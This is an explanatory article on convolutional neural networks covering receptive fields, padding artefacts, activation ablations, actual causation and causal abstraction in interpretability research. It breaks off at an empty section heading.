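# When the features of a convolutional network become causes of its output

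## Layers, features and receptive fields

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model that passes an image, or another signal laid out on a grid, through a sequence of layers to produce an answer. Each layer applies a set of small filters to the numbers the previous layer produced, using the same filters at every position. Training adjusts the filters until the network's answers fit a large set of labelled examples. CNNs classify photographs, find traffic lights in road scenes and outline objects pixel by pixel. They can compute millions of intermediate numbers between image and answer.

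Many of these numbers track recognisable properties of the image, called features, such as an edge at a certain angle, a patch of fur or a wheel. Researchers have long disagreed about when a feature affects the network's output and whether early layers (near the image) matter in the same way as late layers (near the output). The evidence is hard to follow without knowing how the numbers are computed and how much of the image each one depends on.

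### From pixels to a score

The basic operation is simple enough to do on paper. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a textbook chapter, starts from a 3×3 grid holding the numbers 0 to 8 and a 2×2 filter, or kernel, with the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3. Place the kernel over the top-left corner, multiply each number by the weight above it and add up: 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. A convolutional layer does this across the whole image and adds a constant, the bias, to each result. (Mathematicians call this operation cross-correlation, since true convolution flips the kernel first. Training finds the weights either way, so the difference has no practical effect.)

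A kernel with the two weights 1 and −1 side by side detects vertical edges by subtracting from each pixel its right-hand neighbour. On a white image with a black band down the middle, the output is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, the edges become horizontal and the output is 0 everywhere. The textbook then shows that training can recover the kernel using only the input and the desired output. After ten small corrections, the learned weights are about 1.04 and −0.93.

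A unit is an element of a layer that outputs one number, called its activation, at one position. The units in a layer that apply the same filter at different positions form a channel. A colour photograph enters the network as three channels (red, green and blue), and each filter normally spans all the channels of the layer below. Fleuret points out in the lecture slides *Convolutions* that the kernel slides across rows and columns but not across channels. Much of the literature uses "unit" or "neuron" for a whole channel, so a reader can miscount the units by a factor of thousands.

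VGG-16 is a convenient example because its design is regular and heavily studied. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced it to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It takes a 224×224 colour image and has thirteen convolutional layers in five groups, all with 3×3 kernels. The first layer has 64 filters of 27 weights each, so it has 64 channels of 224×224 units, or about 3.2 million activations. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 14×14 units, or about 100,000 activations.

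After each convolution, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinearity like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one large convolution. After each group of convolutions, max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each 2×2 block, which halves the height and width of the grid. Finally, three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, turn the last grid into 1,000 raw scores called logits, one per class. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a feature affects them only if it changes some logits more than others.

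Many networks after VGG-16, especially the ResNet family, add skip connections. A skip connection adds the input of one or more convolutions to their output, so a block whose convolutions compute F(x) outputs x + F(x). The image therefore reaches a late layer along many paths, some with far fewer convolutions than others.

### Setting an activation by hand

Because the layers run in a fixed order, anyone with a copy of the network can intervene by stopping it partway, changing an activation and running the remaining layers on the altered values. The weights and all the earlier layers stay the same, and the change in the output is the causal effect of the intervention. An ablation is an intervention that removes a unit, a channel or a concept spread over several channels, usually by replacing the activations with zero or their average. If a channel's activations are usually around 5 on real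 images, replacing them with zero gives the later layers an input unlike anything in training, and part of the measured effect then comes from how unusual that input is.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* why intervening on a channel tells us more than observing it. One network they studied was a generator, which runs in the opposite direction from a classifier and turns random numbers into a picture, in this case of a kitchen. A threshold on one of its channels predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window. But the generator often drew large windows when that channel's activation was low, and the correlation alone did not show whether the channel helped to produce them.

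In a generator of church scenes, the researchers set the 20 channels that best matched trees to zero, without retraining, and the number of tree pixels across 10,000 pictures fell by 53.3%. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. They also set 20 door channels to high values at chosen places. A door appeared readily on a building but almost never in the sky or on a tree, even though the intervention was the same. The effect of a feature therefore depends on the other activations around it.

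The smallest intervention is a slight change to an activation. Its effect per unit of change is the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the software that trains networks computes these derivatives for every activation in a single backward pass. However, the derivatives only describe the effects of small changes. When a ReLU's input is well below zero, a small change to the input has no effect on the ReLU's output, but a large enough increase does.

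### From edges to objects

The idea that vision builds complex features out of simple ones is older than convolutional networks. According to Dive into Deep Learning, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of animals between 1959 and 1968 and found that its lower levels respond to edges and related shapes. The term "receptive field" also comes from neurophysiology.

Trained CNNs show a similar order. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed crowd workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated a channel. They asked the workers to name the common theme and place it on a six-step scale, from simple elements and colours through textures, surfaces, parts and objects to whole scenes. Simple elements and colours were more common in early layers, and objects and scenes in late ones. A network trained on scenes had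 more object detectors than one with the same architecture trained on objects, which had more part detectors. These counts include only the channels whose theme fitted more than three quarters of the images, about 60% of each layer.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labelling. The method compares the regions where a channel is most active with hand-made outlines of 1,197 concepts. It assigns the channel the concept with the best overlap, provided the shared area exceeds 4% of the combined area. In AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Bau and colleagues (2020) applied a similar method to a VGG-16 trained on scenes and found channels for 51 object classes and 22 parts in the last convolutional layer. Two layers earlier, they found channels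 for 28 object classes and 25 parts, the most parts in any layer.

The progression is a tendency, and the labels are imprecise, since they require an overlap of only 4%. *Network Dissection* also does worse on early layers because its list of concepts has few words for low-level patterns. Human raters accepted its labels for 71% of the interpretable channels in AlexNet's fifth layer but only 37% in the first. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) concludes that filters, even in combination, are weak part detectors, because they also fire away from the part. A single layer can also hold different kinds of features. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes two channels in the same layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. One responds to a dark grid at any angle, and the other responds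 to a circular shape, but only in the lower half of its receptive field.

*Network Dissection* also mixed the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer by a random rotation, so that each new channel was a weighted blend of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%. The mixed layer still holds the same information, since a network that first undoes the rotation gives the same answers as before. Training therefore seems to line up concepts with single channels, but the network's accuracy does not depend on this. A feature can equally be a direction in a layer's activations, which is a particular blend of many channels.

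### How the receptive field grows

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. Nothing outside that region can change the unit's activation. Two numbers per layer are enough to compute its size: r, the width of the field in pixels, and j, the distance in input pixels between the centres of neighbouring units' fields. Both start at 1 for the image itself. A layer with kernel size k and stride s (the number of positions the kernel moves at each step) changes them as follows:

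r_l = r_(l-1) + (k_l - 1) j_(l-1)

j_l = j_(l-1) s_l

A unit in layer l takes in k neighbouring units of the layer below, the first of which covers r_(l-1) pixels, while each of the remaining k − 1 adds j_(l-1) more. A stride of 2 doubles the spacing j between neighbouring units, so every later kernel adds twice as many pixels to the width. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) solve an equivalent recurrence in closed form in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The final width is 1 plus the sum, over all layers, of (k − 1) times the product of all earlier strides.

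In VGG-16, every convolution has kernel size k = 3 and stride s = 1, and every pooling layer has k = 2 and s = 2. The first convolution has a receptive field of 1 + 2×1 = 3 pixels, and the second has a receptive field of 3 + 2×1 = 5. The first pooling layer adds one pixel, which makes 6, and doubles the spacing between neighboring units to 2 pixels. The next convolution therefore adds 2×2 = 4 pixels instead of 2.

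| Group | Field after each convolution (pixels) | Spacing at the convolutions | Field after pooling | Spacing after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10, 14 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 24, 32, 40 | 4 | 44 | 8 |
| 4 | 60, 76, 92 | 8 | 100 | 16 |
| 5 | 132, 164, 196 | 16 | 212 | 32 |

On a 224-pixel image, the receptive field at the seventh convolution covers about 3% of the area, and the field at the thirteenth, which is 196 pixels wide, covers about 77%. The first fully connected layer combines all 7×7 positions left after the last pooling, so its field is 404 pixels wide and covers the whole image. *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (2018), which labels the image patches behind strong activations, uses only the fifth, sixth and seventh layers of VGG-16, because the patches of the first layers are too small to classify and those of the last layers contain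 most of the picture.

Other designs have much larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels for ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, all much wider than the images these networks usually process. Skip connections create several paths with receptive fields of different sizes, and if these fields share a centre, the largest is the receptive field of the whole network.

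### The effective receptive field

The formula shows which pixels can affect a unit, but not how much each one does. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to that pixel. They defined the effective receptive field as the part of the receptive field where this influence is not negligible. A central pixel has many more paths to the unit through the intermediate layers than a pixel at the edge.

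The derivation starts with the simplest case, n convolutional layers with stride one, equal weights and no ReLU. Along one axis, the influence of a pixel is proportional to the number of paths from it to the unit. Two layers with kernels of width 3 give the counts 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. With kernels of width 2, the counts are the binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as n grows. For unequal positive weights that sum to one, the influence of a pixel equals the probability that n independent random steps, drawn according to the weights, end at that pixel. By the central limit theorem, this distribution is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation proportional to √n. For equal weights and kernel size k, the standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12).

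The theoretical field, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of layers n, so the fraction of it that the effective field covers shrinks as 1/√n. With 3×3 kernels, ten layers give a theoretical field 21 pixels wide and an effective field with a standard deviation of 2.6 pixels. Forty layers give 81 and 5.2 pixels, so quadrupling the depth only doubles the effective width.

The result rests on assumptions that no trained network meets exactly. Real weights differ from layer to layer and are often negative. For random weights with an average of zero, Luo and colleagues apply the argument to the variance of the derivatives, and with ReLU they must also assume that the pattern of active and inactive units is independent of the weights. Their simulations still came close to the theory. On logarithmic axes, they measured slopes of 0.56 for the effective size and −0.43 for its share of the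 field, compared with predicted slopes of 0.5 and −0.5. They also found that skip connections shrink the effective field, while strides and training enlarge it. In a ResNet trained to label street scenes pixel by pixel, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and the effective field grew from about 100 pixels wide before training to about 150 after.

Zhou and colleagues had reached a compatible result in 2014 by a cruder and more direct method. They covered 11-by-11-pixel patches of an image at about 5,000 positions and recorded how much a unit's activation changed. In the network trained on scenes, the measured receptive field was 17.8 pixels against a theoretical 19 after the first pooling layer, 37.4 against 67 after the second, and 72 against 195 after the last, a fall from 94% of the theoretical size to 37%.

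Strides complicate the square-root law because the size of each step in the random walk is proportional to the spacing at its layer, so the late layers dominate. If all of VGG-16's weights were equal and its pooling took averages, the standard deviation at the thirteenth convolution would be about 26 pixels, and the last three convolutions would supply nearly three quarters of the variance. About 95% of the influence along each axis would fall within about 106 of the 196 pixels. Recent measurements fit this stride-adjusted law better than the plain one. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports the effective field of ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs at successive stages, each of which halves the resolution. The field grew by an average factor of 2.29 per stage, close to the stride of 2.

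*Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (2025), which uses CNNs to predict how the fine structure of materials changes, notes that networks also adapt their effective receptive fields during training to the correlations in the data. Designers can widen the field deliberately, as *UniConvNet* (2025) does by combining 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 kernels while keeping the field's Gaussian shape.

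### Units near the border

A 3×3 kernel centred on a corner pixel extends past the edge of the image, so most networks pad each layer's input with a rim of zeros. Padding keeps the grid from shrinking at every convolution, and Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mind the Pad* that it also reduces a bias against the edges. A 3×3 kernel covers an interior pixel in nine of its positions, but it covers a corner pixel in only one without padding and four with a one-pixel rim.

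The padded zeros are still an artificial signal, and their effect spreads inward from layer to layer. Alsallakh and colleagues fed an all-zero image to a traffic-light detector. The first layer's average output was uniform, but the second layer's deviated in a one-pixel band at the border. The band grew thicker with every further layer, until line-shaped artefacts ran into the interior. In a real street scene, a clearly visible traffic light in one of these bands received a detection score of only 7%. Shifting the picture up or down made the score high again. Padding with mirrored pixels from the image instead of zeros made the light detectable in the positions where the detector had missed it.

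Networks also learn to use the image border. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) searched three pretrained networks for filters that respond very differently at the border than they do even to ordinary edges in the image. They found 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, spread across many depths and making up roughly 2% of the filters examined. In the examples they inspected, the distinctive response disappeared under mirror padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) finds that zero padding improves accuracy more near the border, and takes this as evidence that padding supplies information about position. According to *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), padding also supplies this information in networks that generate images, because zeros in a local patch indicate how far away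 the boundary is.

In late layers, almost every unit is close enough to the border for its receptive field to extend past the image. The thirteenth convolution of VGG-16 has 14×14 positions, spaced 16 pixels apart, and the field of the corner unit begins 90 pixels outside the image. By the formulas of Araujo and colleagues, only the four central positions out of 196 have fields wholly inside the image. Units in the same channel can then prefer different patterns, as Zipser (2018) shows in *Node Specificity in Convolutional Deep Nets Depends on Receptive Field Position and Size*. He generated the preferred input of single units in a GoogLeNet trained on pictures of people. For a channel with small fields, the preferred pattern was the same at every position. For one channel with large fields, it was a mid-sized torso at one position, a large face at another, and a face with two small figures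 behind it at a third. These visualisations cover only a few channels, so they do not show how common the effect is, but they are reason enough for caution about giving a late channel a single label.

### What a small field rules out

A unit cannot detect a pattern larger than its receptive field. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) describes the size of the field as a natural upper limit on the size of the features a unit can extract. A unit in the first layer of VGG-16 has a field of 3×3 pixels, so it can detect an edge or a change of colour, but it can never contribute to the answer "bicycle" by detecting a wheel. In practice the limit is smaller still, because the effective field is smaller than the theoretical one, and a pattern that fills the theoretical field falls largely on pixels with little influence. Researchers have tested how much local evidence is enough for a correct answer by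 building networks with deliberately small fields.

A unit's receptive field limits its inputs but not how far its effects can spread. In VGG-16, the activation of a first-layer unit in the middle of the grid feeds into nine positions of the second layer, in all 64 channels. By the thirteenth and last convolutional layer, it can affect 144 of the 196 positions in each of the 512 channels. Changing that activation can therefore alter most of the last convolutional layer and every logit after it, even though the unit itself responds only to a 3×3 patch of pixels.

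## How a layer can determine the output when no single feature is the reason

Even an early unit can affect every logit, but this does not mean that it noticeably changes the answer or helps to explain it. Writing the network as a formula makes it easier to distinguish these claims.

### Why every complete layer determines the output

A network with L layers computes its output y from an image x by applying L functions in order, so y = f_L(...f_2(f_1(x))...). Let h be the activations of layer l. The remaining functions, f_(l+1) to f_L, together make up one function g, so y = g(h). This is true for every layer. Training has already fixed the weights of g, so h determines the output in the sense that two images that produce exactly the same h also produce the same y, however different they look.

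To determine the output, a layer must be complete, which means that every path from the image to the output passes through it. Any whole layer of VGG-16 is complete. In a ResNet block, the sum x + F(x) is complete, but the convolutions' output F(x) is not complete by itself, because the skip connection carries x around the convolutions.

The activations of VGG-16's first layer determine its output, and so do those of its last convolutional layer and even the pixels of the image. We therefore cannot distinguish early layers from late ones by whether they determine the output. An early layer also determines every later layer, but a later layer usually does not determine an earlier one, because ReLU and pooling discard information. We also cannot infer that an individual unit affects the output from the fact that its layer determines it. For example, if y = h1 + 0 × h2, the pair (h1, h2) determines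 y, although h2 has no effect on y.

### Four claims about one feature

Suppose a late channel responds to wheels and the network labels a photograph "bicycle". Someone who attributes this label to the wheel channel may only mean that the channel belongs to a layer that, as a whole, determines the output. This is true of every channel in the layer, including any that later layers don't use.

A stronger claim is that changing this channel alone would change the output. This is the but-for test from law, under which something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. The claim is definite only if it specifies the replacement value and which output would change. For example, zeroing the wheel channel might lower the bicycle logit from 9 to 8 while the runner-up stays at 6, which changes the score without changing the label.

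The but-for test fails when several features can substitute for one another. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed a broader notion for such cases, called actual causation, under which a feature can be part of a cause even if removing it alone does not change the output.

Finally, the claim may be that the wheels are a reason for the answer, meaning that they favour "bicycle" over other answers and help a person understand the decision. A feature that raises every logit equally does not favour any answer. A feature that adds 2 to the logits for "bicycle" and "motorcycle" alone is a reason for "bicycle" rather than "cat", but not for "bicycle" rather than "motorcycle". Reasons also vary in strength, which one theory quantifies.

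A reason must also be something a person can understand. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) discuss a network that detects pedestrians. A user might want to know whether the network reacted to a head. The researchers accept that naming one neuron as the cause of a detection may be "technically correct", but this doesn't answer the user's question. The user can't even ask it if single neurons are the only things to intervene on.

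A feature can be a reason for an output without being a but-for cause of it, or the reverse. The wheels may be a good reason for the label "bicycle" even if removing the wheel channel does not change it, because the frame and the handlebars are enough. In a photograph on the border between two classes, changing a single edge unit may flip the label, although an edge at that spot does not generally favour either class.

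The phrase "causal feature" is also used to describe causes in the world rather than in the network. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016) calls a feature causal if it causes an object to be present in a scene, and anticausal if the object's presence causes the feature. For cars, asphalt is causal, while wheels and the car's shadow are anticausal. These labels depend on what would happen if someone removed things from the scene. A wheel channel can have a large effect on the network's answer "car" even though wheels do not cause cars to be there.

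### Two layers that cancel out

Harradon and colleagues also argue briefly that a layer's activations need not have any special status. One can insert two linear layers into a trained network, with weight matrices W1 and W2 that are inverses of each other. W1 mixes the activations and W2 restores them, so the output stays the same for every image. The activations between the two new layers can therefore be any invertible mixture of the originals.

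A layer with two units shows how this affects causal claims. Let h = (3, 1) and y = h1 + h2 = 4. The matrix W1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] mixes the activations into z1 = h1 + h2 = 4 and z2 = h1 − h2 = 2. The inverse matrix recovers h1 = (z1 + z2)/2 = 3 and h2 = (z1 − z2)/2 = 1. Adding these gives y = z1, because z2 cancels.

| Unit set to zero | Values of (h1, h2) that the rest of the network receives | Output y |
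|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 1) | 4 |
| h1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| z1 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| z2 | (2, 2) | 4 |

Removing h1 lowers the output y by 3, and removing h2 lowers it by 1. In the mixed layer, only z1 affects y; z2 has no effect, whatever its value. Both layers determine y, but two units matter in the h layer and only one in the mixed layer, even though the output is the same with or without the inserted layers.

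These results do not contradict each other, because the interventions are different. Setting z2 to zero replaces (3, 1) with (2, 2), which changes both original units but keeps their sum the same. Making that change directly in the original layer gives the same output. Moving the layer along (1, 1) changes y and moving it along (1, −1) does not, however the layer is divided into units. The argument is a good reason to consider directions as well as units when looking for features, and to state exactly which change an experiment made.

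The example is weaker as an argument against single units in real networks, because ReLU acts on each unit separately and so gives the actual units a special role. If h = (1, 3), then z = (4, −2). A ReLU between the two inserted layers would change z to (4, 0), and W2 would then return (2, 2) instead of (1, 3). Training also tends to align recognisable concepts with single channels, as the rotation of AlexNet's fifth layer showed. But Harradon and colleagues conclude only that activation values do not necessarily have special relevance, and the example supports that.

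Setting z1 to zero also gives h2 the value −1, which no ReLU layer can output. To avoid combinations of activations that no image would produce, Harradon and colleagues prefer to intervene on a few concepts that a second network extracts from the activations.

### Two out of three

Redundancy causes a different problem, even if everyone agrees on the units. For example, suppose three units a, b and c each have activation 1, and the output is 1 if at least two of them are active and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units are enough to compute this output. If s = a + b + c, then y = ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) is 0, 0, 1 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

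Setting any one of the three units to zero leaves the output at 1 because the other two keep it there, but setting any two to zero reduces the output to 0. Ablating the units one at a time therefore shows an effect of exactly zero for each, even though the three together determine the output.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition that covers this case. It applies to any set of variables linked by equations without loops, and a CNN fits this description: the activations are the variables, and the filters and ReLUs supply the equations. A set of variables with certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

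- The variables actually have those values, and the outcome actually occurs.
- Changing the variables to some other values would prevent the outcome, if necessary while holding certain other variables at their actual values.
- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Halpern calls each member of such a set "part of a cause". Any variable that passes the but-for test is an actual cause by itself.

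Holding other variables fixed helps when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy does not throw, so her throw is an actual cause, while Billy's is not. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed other variables to take values they did not actually have, such as "Billy does not throw". The modified version only allows them to be held at their actual values.

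With the three units, no single unit is an actual cause, because freezing the other two leaves them active. Each of the pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} is an actual cause, but the set of all three is not, because it contains smaller causes.

A unit's degree of responsibility measures how close it is to making the difference alone. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the variable. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five votes would have to switch before any one of the others became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 result, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, adapt the degree to the modified definition. Their formula is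 1/k, where k is the smallest possible total of variables in the cause and variables held fixed. Both formulas give each of the three units a responsibility of 1/2.

| Active units needed | Effect of removing one of three | Actual causes | Responsibility of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | none | all three units together | 1/3 |
| two | none | each pair | 1/2 |
| three | output falls to 0 | each unit alone | 1 |

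The degrees of responsibility are not shares of the output, since three degrees of 1/2 add up to more than one. If n units are active and the output needs at least t of them, switching it off requires removing n − t + 1 units, and each unit has a responsibility of 1/(n − t + 1). With 100 active units and a threshold of 50, each unit's responsibility is 1/51, and there are about 10^29 minimal causes, too many for a list of them to be useful as an explanation.

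Whether a feature counts as a cause also depends on which variables the causal model includes. The two-of-three output contains two intermediate units, p = ReLU(s − 1) = 2 and q = ReLU(s − 2) = 1, with y = p − q. If the model includes them, we can hold q at 1 while setting a to 0. This lowers p to 1 and the output to 0, so a is now an actual cause by itself. Its responsibility is still 1/2, because one variable changes and one is held fixed. Halpern gives a similar example in which lightning and a dropped match each suffice to start a forest fire. Adding variables that record how the fire started makes each a cause rather than part of one. Halpern considers this a strength of the definition, because someone who includes such variables presumably cares about the mechanism. In the network, however, the result depends on the state p = 1 and q = 1, which no image could produce.

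*Activation-Deactivation* (2025) avoids the question by treating the whole network as one step from the input features to the output. This leaves no intermediate variables to freeze, and a feature's responsibility is one divided by the size of the cause. This approach is reasonable for explaining an output in terms of image regions, but it doesn't explain the role of the layers in between.

Several methods have applied these ideas to image classifiers. *CausAdv* (2024) removes the filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time and counts a filter as causal only if the predicted probability falls. In the two-of-three example, this test would count none of the three units as causal. It will miss fewer features in practice, because probabilities usually shift a little even when the label stays the same, but it still underrates features that back each other up. *Causal Explanations for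 Image Classifiers* (2024) instead divides the image into four regions and tests combinations of them, because there is no reason to expect any single region to be the cause. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), Debbi (2021) assigned each filter a degree of responsibility for a class and projected these degrees back onto regions of the image.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, computed the minimal actual causes of predictions by networks with true-or-false inputs, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income. They found more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of the instances. The inputs also depended on one another, as when high expenses lead to negative cashflow. In a case study of a US food assistance programme, ignoring these dependencies more than doubled the median number of reported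 causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under the researchers' model. Finding exact causes can take a lot of computation. The method handled up to 28 variables within three minutes per instance, but the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has about 100,000 activations. Alechina and colleagues prove that computing responsibility is NP-complete even if switching a variable on can never switch another off, so no known method is fast in every case.

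### Networks as mathematical objects

Some philosophers doubt that any of this is causation. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that a trained network is an abstract object with no causes in the strict sense. The chip that runs the network does contain causal processes, since its electrical states cause other electrical states. But people who ask why a network gave a certain answer want to understand the function it computes, and a different chip would compute the same function. Buijsman adds that networks are software, and that recent accounts treat software as an abstract specification linked to physical machines but not identical to any of them.

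Buijsman replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, which means that the output would have been different if the input or an internal value had been different. Such statements sound odd in mathematics, where 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Buijsman follows Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, who evaluate them by considering impossible worlds as well as possible ones. For a network, an easier way is to run the program with the altered value.

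The definition of an intervention needs almost no revision after this change. In the philosopher James Woodward's account, an intervention on a variable cuts it off from its usual influences, affects the outcome only through that variable, and is independent of other influences on the outcome. Setting an activation by hand meets these conditions if "influence" means dependence instead of causation. The formulas of Halpern and others then apply unchanged.

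The harder problem is the direction of explanation. The equation y = h1 + h2 can be rearranged as h1 = y − h2, so the mathematics alone doesn't establish that h1 explains y and not the reverse. Some philosophers reply that many different inputs could produce the same change in the output, so a change in the output implies no definite change in the inputs. Buijsman disagrees, because existing tools do find the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. He argues instead that the direction comes from the order in which a program runs. Changing an input alters the values computed later, but overwriting the output during the run leaves the input unchanged.

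Buijsman's view doesn't change any experimental result. If an ablation lowers a logit by 3, it does so whether the drop counts as a causal effect or a counterfactual dependence. But the view rules out explanations that treat the layers themselves as physical processes acting on one another, since "cause" here means only that a specified change makes a difference.

### Causal abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take the opposite position. In their view, explaining a system by the computation it performs is a kind of causal explanation, because it identifies what makes a difference to the result and how to control that result. It then becomes important to know when a complicated network carries out a simple, understandable procedure. They answer this using causal abstraction. A simple model is an abstraction of a network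 if intervening on the model has the same results as making the matching interventions on the corresponding parts of the network.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows how to test whether a simple procedure is an abstraction of a network. In one example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two before adding the third. We run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and save the activations where the first sum should be. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations at that place with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the outputs match the procedure's results for all pairs of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the third number, the procedure is an abstraction of the network.

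This kind of swap, called an interchange intervention, has two advantages over setting activations to zero. The inserted values come from a real input, so they are less likely to be impossible, though their combination with the rest of the network's state may still be unusual. The test also helps identify what role the activations play, whereas an effect size measures only how much they change the output. The 2021 paper also describes a network built so that a probe, a small model trained to read information from activations, recovers information that does not affect the output. The unit z2 is such a case because it holds the exact difference between h1 and h2 but has no effect on y.

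Geiger, Harding and Icard also allow a translation, which replaces the network's variables with others that carry the same information, so a part of the network need not be a single unit or a group of units. The two inverse layers are a simple example. One test case was a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural procedure is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Geiger and others could not find the results of the within-pair comparisons in any set of individual units, but they did find them after rotating the activations of a hidden layer.

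Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others. It shows that if any translation is allowed, then under mild assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The translations in the proof are contrived, and Sutter's group found them hard to learn in practice. One response is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard keep the broad definition but deny that everything it admits is a good explanation. They argue that a good explanation also predicts what the network will do with new inputs. So even a successful causal test may not provide a reason that a person could use.

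Geiger, Harding and Icard describe their central relation as one between two abstract objects, and Buijsman wants to keep the same formal tools. Both sides accept that changing an internal value and rerunning the network reveals something real about the network. They disagree only about whether to call this "causal", and no measurement on a network could settle that.

### What counts as evidence

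Two papers from 2026 argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write about language models, but their distinctions apply equally to CNNs. They separate three kinds of claim, following a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- An association: the wheel channel tends to be active when the network answers "bicycle".
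- An intervention effect: setting the channel to zero lowers the bicycle score by a certain average amount over a set of photographs.
- A counterfactual: for this particular photograph, the answer would have been different if the channel had been zero.

Researchers cannot establish the effect of an intervention from evidence of an association, or what would have happened in a single case from an average effect. Joshi and colleagues therefore want them to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow and the alternative explanations their evidence cannot rule out. Input-output tests, for example, cannot distinguish the network with the two inverse layers from the original.

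If a CNN is fixed and the change to one unit is precisely stated, anyone can test a counterfactual claim by rerunning the same photograph with the new value. The view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled data therefore seems too pessimistic for this case. Claims about a concept are difficult to verify, because there are many ways to remove "wheels" from a layer, and they may not all give the same result.

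*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers neural networks in general and draws on neuroscience, where the same problems arose earlier. Information about an object's category can be read from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise the object. Even when a part is known to matter, its role may be unclear. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their song, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption comes partly from the shock to other circuits. In language models, when researchers ablate certain components, later ones partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect from ablation can therefore mean either that the component does little or that other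 components have compensated for its loss.

Combined interventions can tell these possibilities apart. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover before the delay ended. Silencing only one half at a time would not have revealed that each could support the other. The units in the two-of-three network also have to be removed in pairs, because removing them one at a time does not distinguish them from units that do nothing.

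Testing channels alone and in groups quickly takes a large number of experiments in a real CNN. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so for a single image it takes 512 ablations to test each channel alone, 130,816 to test every pair, and more than 22 million to test every group of three.

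## Removing filters and concepts at different depths

Because the number of possible groups of channels grows quickly, most ablation studies remove one channel at a time or a few groups chosen by a rule. These studies differ on which layers matter most, partly because they choose channels and measure the damage in different ways.

### How an ablation works

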